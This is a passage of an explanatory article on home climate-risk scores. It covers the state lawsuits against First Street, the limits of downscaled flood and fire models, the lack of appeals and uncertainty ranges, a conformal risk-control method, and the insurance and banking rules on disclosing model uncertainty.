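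Florida filed a similar suit on 23 October 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, who was running for reelection, called the scores "alarmist". Florida accuses First Street of activism and of profiting from information about "fake" risks, according to a Bloomberg report published in Claims Journal. This accusation is much broader than Nebraska's central claim and harder to support, because many Florida homes do flood, and a model can exaggerate a risk that is real. MSCI did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

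Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, told Bloomberg that she had concerns about First Street's marketing, but that such a lawsuit "could chill the provision of physical climate-risk data in general". She noted that scientific models can disagree without anyone meaning to deceive. Her worry applies more to Florida's argument than to Nebraska's. Companies can keep publishing if they can avoid liability by stating their limits clearly. But if a court punishes a company merely because its estimates are higher than FEMA's, the safest course is to sell estimates privately to banks and insurers, who would then know more about a house's risk than the family buying it.

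Law360 covered the dispute in November in *Florida AG's First Street Suit Targets Climate Risk Scores*. Neither court seems to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Scores finer than the model

Nebraska alleges that First Street's flood model represents the ground in squares 30 metres wide and then "downscales" the results to 3 metres. Schubert and colleagues also describe a 30-metre elevation grid in their Los Angeles comparison. Each 30-metre square contains 100 of the 3-metre squares, so most of the apparent detail must come from outside the simulation.

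Downscaling can have a physical basis. A modeller can calculate the height of the water surface on the coarse grid and subtract the ground height shown on a more detailed map. If the water stands at 101.0 metres above sea level, a house at 100.9 metres gets 10 cm of water and its neighbour at 101.2 metres stays dry. Two adjoining homes can therefore properly have very different scores, although many of the owners' complaints treat such differences as absurd. The finer map sharpens the boundary between wet and dry, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulated water level. If that level is 20 cm too high, neither house would actually flood.

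The width of a map's squares doesn't determine the smallest difference in height the map can record. A map with wide squares can still give their elevation to the nearest centimetre. Nebraska is therefore wrong to argue, in its own explanation of the problem, that a model with 10-foot (3-metre) squares can't register the state's gentle slopes.

The mismatch is easier to see for wildfire. First Street's *Fire Model* states a resolution of 30 metres, yet the data include a score for each building. Two houses in the same 30-metre square get the same simulated fire. First Street uses building characteristics to estimate whether a house would burn down, but its fire score measures only exposure to fire. There is therefore good evidence that the scores are more detailed than the simulations behind them. It is much less clear how many scores are wrong as a result, because checking would require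 records of floods and fires at individual buildings.

### One house instead of a thousand

A bank with thousands of mortgages can use estimates that would mislead the owners of individual houses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 homes a 10% chance of flooding each year, but half of them actually have a 2% chance and the other half an 18% chance. The bank should expect an average of 100 of the homes to flood each year, as the model predicts. But the 10% estimate is five times the true risk for the first group of owners and just over half the true risk for the second.

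First Street sells data to institutions with many properties and shows scores from the same models to people buying a single home. In 2020, the floodplain managers warned about using large national datasets for single parcels, and the large disagreements between companies over individual addresses support their warning. Averaging over a large portfolio can reduce errors that vary from home to home, but not errors that all the estimates share, such as the twofold overstatement of damage that Nebraska alleges.

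A wrong input is also a much bigger problem for one house than for a bank's total, which a single mistake would barely change. John Simeone's home in New Hampshire stands 60 feet above the nearest river, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Nebraska cites. The flood score of 9 on its Zillow listing linked to a report for a different address. First Street fixed the address after the newspaper asked about it, and the score fell to 7.

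### A missing range and no appeal

First Street's wildfire data offer paying business clients far more than a score, including more probabilities than the public gets. For every building, the data give the yearly chance of a fire, the likely length of the flames and the chance that the fire would destroy the building, under two scenarios for future emissions. None of the listed columns gives a range for the model's own error, so clients could not tell from them where the model works badly.

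Owners who find an error have few options. First Street does not, "as a rule", change scores in response to individual disputes, according to its policy as quoted by Nebraska. It does invite information about shared defences such as levees and pump stations. People who buy a full report can enter details of their own home to get a more accurate estimate, but this doesn't change the public score, which still applies when they sell the house.

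If First Street accepted every well-founded appeal from sellers, the remaining scores would understate risk on average, because sellers have reason to dispute a score that is too high but not one that is too low. That bias is a reason to check scores for errors in both directions, but it doesn't justify refusing appeals over clear mistakes. First Street removed one property, whose map wrongly showed a ditch running through the living room, from its site after the owner complained to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.

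First Street's own published policy is strong evidence that the company restricts appeals. The evidence of harm is mostly owners' accounts, including one from an owner who blamed the score for four lost sales. These accounts don't show whether the buyers had other reasons to withdraw.

### Choosing a convenient score, or rejecting them all

Companies also disagreed about the risks to Simeone's home. First Street rated its flood risk as severe, while HazardHub rated it as extremely low. First Street rated its wind risk as minor, while a third company, ClimateCheck, rated it as extreme. A seller could truthfully advertise HazardHub's flood rating and First Street's wind rating, and an insurer that wanted to charge more could cite the other two.

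Nebraska repeats CarbonPlan's warning about such choices but gives no example of a company that made one. The disagreement between vendors shows that companies could make such choices, but evidence that any company has done so would have to come from its internal records.

People can also misuse a score by dismissing the whole product because of one visible mistake. Nebraska found many such mistakes. First Street's page for South Sioux City listed coastal flooding as a hazard, although the city is about 1,000 miles from the nearest ocean. Its wildfire page for McCook mentioned Seattle's investment in fire protection and reported that 34 out of 32 facilities were at risk. First Street later corrected the McCook page.

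These mistakes are good evidence that nobody checked the pages properly, and they undermine First Street's claim to have validated everything on them. They are poor evidence about the flood simulation, because a template can insert the wrong city's name even if the underlying model is sound.

Zillow's decision may be the clearest case of a broad response to a narrower problem. The objections came from a listing service in California, but Zillow removed accurate and inaccurate scores alike from listings across the country. It may have had other reasons for doing so. Buyers now have to follow a link to another company's website to see a home's score, even if the home floods every few years.

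## What should a risk product report, and who can require it?

A home buyer who sees a flood score of 7 out of 10 can't tell how likely the house is to flood or how confident the company is in its estimate. A few sentences beside the score could explain both. Laws and professional rules already require some of this information about the models that insurers and banks use, but they generally don't apply to scores on property websites.

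### A flood score with its uncertainty

In this invented example, a company replaces a bare "7 out of 10" with a short statement:

> We estimate a 26% chance that floodwater will enter this house at least once in the next 30 years, and we are 80% confident that the true chance is between 9% and 53%. This range allows for errors in our rainfall, river and floor-height data, but not for blocked drains or new building upstream. Our estimates are reliable for areas of about 200 homes, but they can't show whether this house is safer than the one next door. We tested the model on 12,000 homes in this region with similar estimates, none of which we had used to build it. Over 20 years we expected 2,400 floods; insurance records show 2,900, most of them from four storms. The model often fails on streets behind levees, but this street is not behind one. We assumed that the ground floor is 0.3 m above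 the street. If it is 1 m above, the chance falls to about 8%. If you send us a measurement, we will correct the estimate here and on property websites.

The range of 9% to 53% is the hardest part to verify, because nobody can observe the true chance for one house. The test on 12,000 homes is the nearest substitute. It found 21% more floods than expected, but just four storms caused most of them, so the excess could reflect a biased model or an unlucky 20 years. A company that left out the number of storms would make the test look much stronger than it is.

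The evidence also has to match the use. *DELUGE*, for example, ranks places well by their chance of an insurance claim, but its outputs are far too high to serve as probabilities. A bank would need a range for the total loss on its mortgages, and an emergency manager would need the chance that several towns flood together. *Comparing Climate Risk Vendors* (Paisley, 2025) gives financial institutions a checklist that starts with the intended use and ends with whether the vendor's measures of uncertainty are meaningful for that use.

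The line about floor height may be the most useful to many buyers, since they can check it with a tape measure. Companies should still test such wording on real buyers, because in the road-salting experiments, percentages made students less likely to protect against a rare cold night.

### From a forecast to the risk of each action

Some researchers want models to go further and estimate what each possible action would cost. Lu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Uncertainty Quantification for Risk Control in Earth System Spatiotemporal Foundation Models*, propose a method for large learned models of the weather and oceans. The model first generates a set of possible futures. For every action, the method then calculates the loss in each future and takes the average:

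estimated risk of an action = average loss from that action over all the forecast samples

Suppose a household can spend $2,000 on barriers that would prevent $20,000 of flood damage, and three of 20 forecast samples show a flood. The estimated risk of doing nothing is $3,000 (3 × $20,000 ÷ 20), so the barriers are worth buying. A small neural network called a risk adapter, trained on past cases, then corrects errors in these averages.

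The last step is a form of conformal prediction, applied to losses instead of the weather. On held-out cases, the team subtracts the predicted risk of each action from the loss it would actually have caused. A high percentile of these differences becomes a margin:

upper limit for an action = corrected risk + margin for that action

If new cases resemble the held-out ones, there is at least a 90% chance that the losses from all the actions stay within their limits. The method recommends the action with the lowest limit. A user can also set a maximum acceptable risk, and the method then picks the cheapest action that stays below it. If no action does, the method can recommend an inspection or fall back on a cautious default.

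Lu and colleagues tested the method on warnings of extreme rain, responses to heatwaves and reserves for renewable energy. In the table, regret is how much worse the chosen action turned out than the best action in hindsight, and loss coverage is the share of losses within the stated limits. All the methods used the same forecasting model.

| Basis for the decision | Regret | Missed events | False alarms | Loss coverage (target 90%) |
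| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single forecast | 0.201 | 19.6% | 14.5% | – |
| Average loss over samples | 0.162 | 16.8% | 12.8% | 82.4% |
| Conformal ranges for the weather | 0.139 | 14.2% | 11.7% | 84.9% |
| An existing conformal method for losses | 0.145 | 15.1% | 10.9% | 89.6% |
| The full method | 0.113 | 9.1% | 11.2% | 90.2% |

The third row shows that calibrating the weather forecast isn't enough. Its ranges contained the actual weather 90.1% of the time, but losses stayed within their limits only 84.9% of the time. The full method did best on every measure except false alarms. A little under half of its improvement over the single forecast came from averaging losses over the samples, which any user of an ensemble can do without new software.

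The guarantee also has a weakness when disasters are rare. It limits the loss that actually occurs, but the household's best choice depends on the average loss. Suppose the house flooded in 8% of the held-out storms, and the model had never given any of those floods more than a 50% chance. The loss then exceeded the prediction by at least $10,000 in 8% of cases. With two actions, the margin is the 95th percentile of this excess, so for doing nothing it is at least $10,000. The formula adds the same margin before every storm, so the method would recommend barriers even when the chance of a flood is 1%. If the house had flooded in only 3% of the storms, the 95th percentile would fall among the dry ones, and the floods would not affect the margin.

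In the team's case study of a marine heatwave off Japan, these margins changed the decision from closer monitoring to a severe advisory. The average forecast put the peak at 1.6°C above normal, but it reached 2.3°C. The estimated risks were 0.18 for monitoring and 0.20 for the advisory. Calibration raised the risk for monitoring to 0.24 and left the risk for the advisory unchanged. The advisory was a good choice here, but a fixed margin of 0.06 against monitoring would also favour it in many milder cases.

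When the team tested the method on unusually extreme events, loss coverage fell to 87.6%, still better than the 76.8% for the weather ranges. The team chose the losses, and no forecaster or emergency manager used the method. The method also treats each decision as final, so it can't be used to compare acting now with waiting for the next forecast. The team leaves that to future work.

A public website couldn't run the whole method, because it has no data on what each visitor stands to lose. But it could publish calibrated probabilities and let visitors enter their own costs.

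### Florida and California: models behind insurance rates

Florida has detailed rules for hurricane loss models. Its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, and insurers that file rates for hurricane cover must use a model the commission has accepted, without adjusting it. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) requires modelling companies to assess the uncertainty in their loss estimates, using confidence intervals or another scientific method, and to identify which inputs cause most of it.

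The commission's worked example varies six properties of a simulated storm at once. Knowing the distance from the centre to the strongest winds would remove about 89% of the variance in losses for a Category 5 hurricane, but only 17% for a Category 1. A company can use these results to see where better data would help most. But all six inputs describe the storm, so the example doesn't show how much uncertainty comes from the damage curve.

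Another standard limits the sampling error of each county's estimate to 2.5%. If a county's average loss is $100 million a year, the standard error must be below $2.5 million. A company can achieve this by simulating more years, but if its damage curve is 20% too low, the estimate will stay 20% too low. The requirement to reproduce insurers' actual losses from past hurricanes, including Irma, Michael and Ian, is a better check on that kind of error.

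The 2025 edition adds a standard on artificial intelligence. Companies must document where they use AI in the model, how they trained it and how they measured its effectiveness. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for the parts that use AI, although those parts still affect whether the whole model passes the other tests. When the commission published the standards, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics and computer systems. A separate team that includes such experts inspects the models. It only verifies information, and the commission decides whether to accept a model.

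California's review focuses more on disclosure. Under regulations from December 2024, the California Department of Insurance (2025) decides what an insurer must make public about a wildfire model when it applies for rates based on that model. In July 2025, Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025) reported the first completed review, of a model from Verisk. The California Department of Insurance (2025) later announced that it had also finished reviewing models from Moody's and Karen Clark and Company, in a process open to the public.

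Completing the review settles what insurers have to disclose, but it doesn't show that a model's probabilities match the fires that occur. A determination lasts four years unless the company substantively changes the model. A learned wildfire model used to set rates would presumably need the same review, and a company that retrained it every year might have to repeat the review each time.

### Actuaries and banks

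In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021) applies to any actuary who selects, uses or reviews a catastrophe model. The actuary should understand the model's basic parts, consider known disagreements among experts and check that the output is reasonable, for instance by comparing it with another model's output. The standard's definition of a model is broad enough to include machine-learning models.

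Under the standard, the actuary's report should name the model and state its purpose, how the actuary validated it and any adjustments to its output, but it doesn't have to include an uncertainty range. The standard also exempts confidential information and doesn't apply to actuaries who only design a model, so it requires little of a company that publishes scores.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, updated its expectations on climate risk in December 2025. Its draft expected firms to "quantify" the uncertainty in their data. After consulting the industry, it decided this was too prescriptive and now expects firms to understand the uncertainty instead (*PS25/25*, 2025). Firms must also understand the main assumptions and limits of data they buy from vendors, and test how their results change under different assumptions.

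A bank could satisfy a weak reading of this expectation by writing that flood data are uncertain, without finding out whether its vendor's loss estimates might be wrong by 10% or by a factor of ten. Other parts of the policy make that harder. According to a passage quoted in Fathom's *Bank of England SS5/25* (2026), firms should reflect the extent of the uncertainty when they decide how much risk to accept, which is difficult without figures. Firms had until June 2026 to review their practices and plan how to close the gaps. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, explains that smaller firms can use simpler tools if they know the tools' limits.

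The regulator also wants firms to assess flooding at individual properties where broader scenarios would miss it. Fathom, which sells flood maps, concludes that postcode-level data are no longer good enough. But vendors disagree most about single addresses, so a bank that replaces a postcode average with a figure for each house may add detail without improving accuracy. Fathom acknowledges that finer flood models have fundamental limits.

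### What home buyers can demand

None of these rules directly covers a score on a property listing. In Florida, a company can publish a flood score for a house without any expert review, even though a model that helps set the hurricane premium for the same house must go through months of it. The commission addresses its report to three officials, including the state's attorney general, who is suing First Street over its scores.

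The British regulator added no disclosure expectations, so a bank that learns its flood data are poor doesn't have to tell the mortgage borrower.

The OECD's *Assessing climate-related risks* recommends requiring disclosure of hazard maps and past damage, and promoting audits of proprietary models. It reports that more than half of US states have no law requiring sellers to disclose previous damage. Until New York closed the loophole, sellers there could pay $500 to avoid disclosing past floods. A requirement to disclose past floods is easier to enforce than a requirement that forecasts be calibrated, because whether a house has flooded is a yes-or-no question, but this disclosure can't replace a forecast.

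Consumer protection lawsuits can punish misleading claims, but only after buyers and sellers have relied on them. A state could instead require any company that publishes scores for individual homes to file its past estimates, so independent analysts could compare them with later floods.

### Secrets, single numbers and disclaimers

Companies may object that such rules would expose trade secrets. Florida addresses this by having experts inspect the models on site and discuss confidential details in closed meetings. If an inspector's notes contain a trade secret, they stay in a sealed envelope until the meeting. This protects the companies, but the public has to trust the inspectors. A company can also keep secret its comparison of the model with claims from Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer, although it has to publish comparisons with other claims. Calibration tests needn't expose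 trade secrets, because they require only a model's estimates and what happened afterwards.

Many users want a single number, as some did after the Grand Forks flood. The invented statement gives them one in its first sentence, so they can stop reading there. Unlike a score of 7, that number is at least a probability, which they can weigh against their own costs.

Whether a range of 9% to 53% is narrow enough to act on depends on the action. The range corresponds to a yearly chance between 0.3% and 2.5%. Suppose moving the boiler and sockets higher would cost the owner $1,500 and save $20,000 in each flood. Ignoring interest, the expected saving over 30 years is between $1,800 and $15,000, so the work is worth paying for across the whole range. Raising the house for $150,000 to save $100,000 per flood would cost more than its expected saving across the whole range. For a $20,000 barrier that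 saves $60,000 per flood, whether the expected saving exceeds the cost depends on where in the range the true chance lies, so the owner has a good reason to pay for a survey first.

Customers may well prefer a vendor that reports a range of 24% to 28% with no evidence over one that honestly reports 9% to 53%. A vendor therefore has little commercial reason to be honest about its uncertainty unless its competitors have to pass the same coverage tests.

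Rules can also produce disclaimers that protect the vendor without helping buyers. A notice that all estimates are "for information only" is the same for every house, so it can't help a buyer decide which estimates to doubt. First Street's admission of "reduced confidence" in the Haldane family's rating would have been far more useful on the listing than in a letter. A regulator could test such warnings by comparing errors in the estimates for homes with and without a warning. If the errors are no larger for homes with a warning, or if every home has one, the warnings are useless to buyers.
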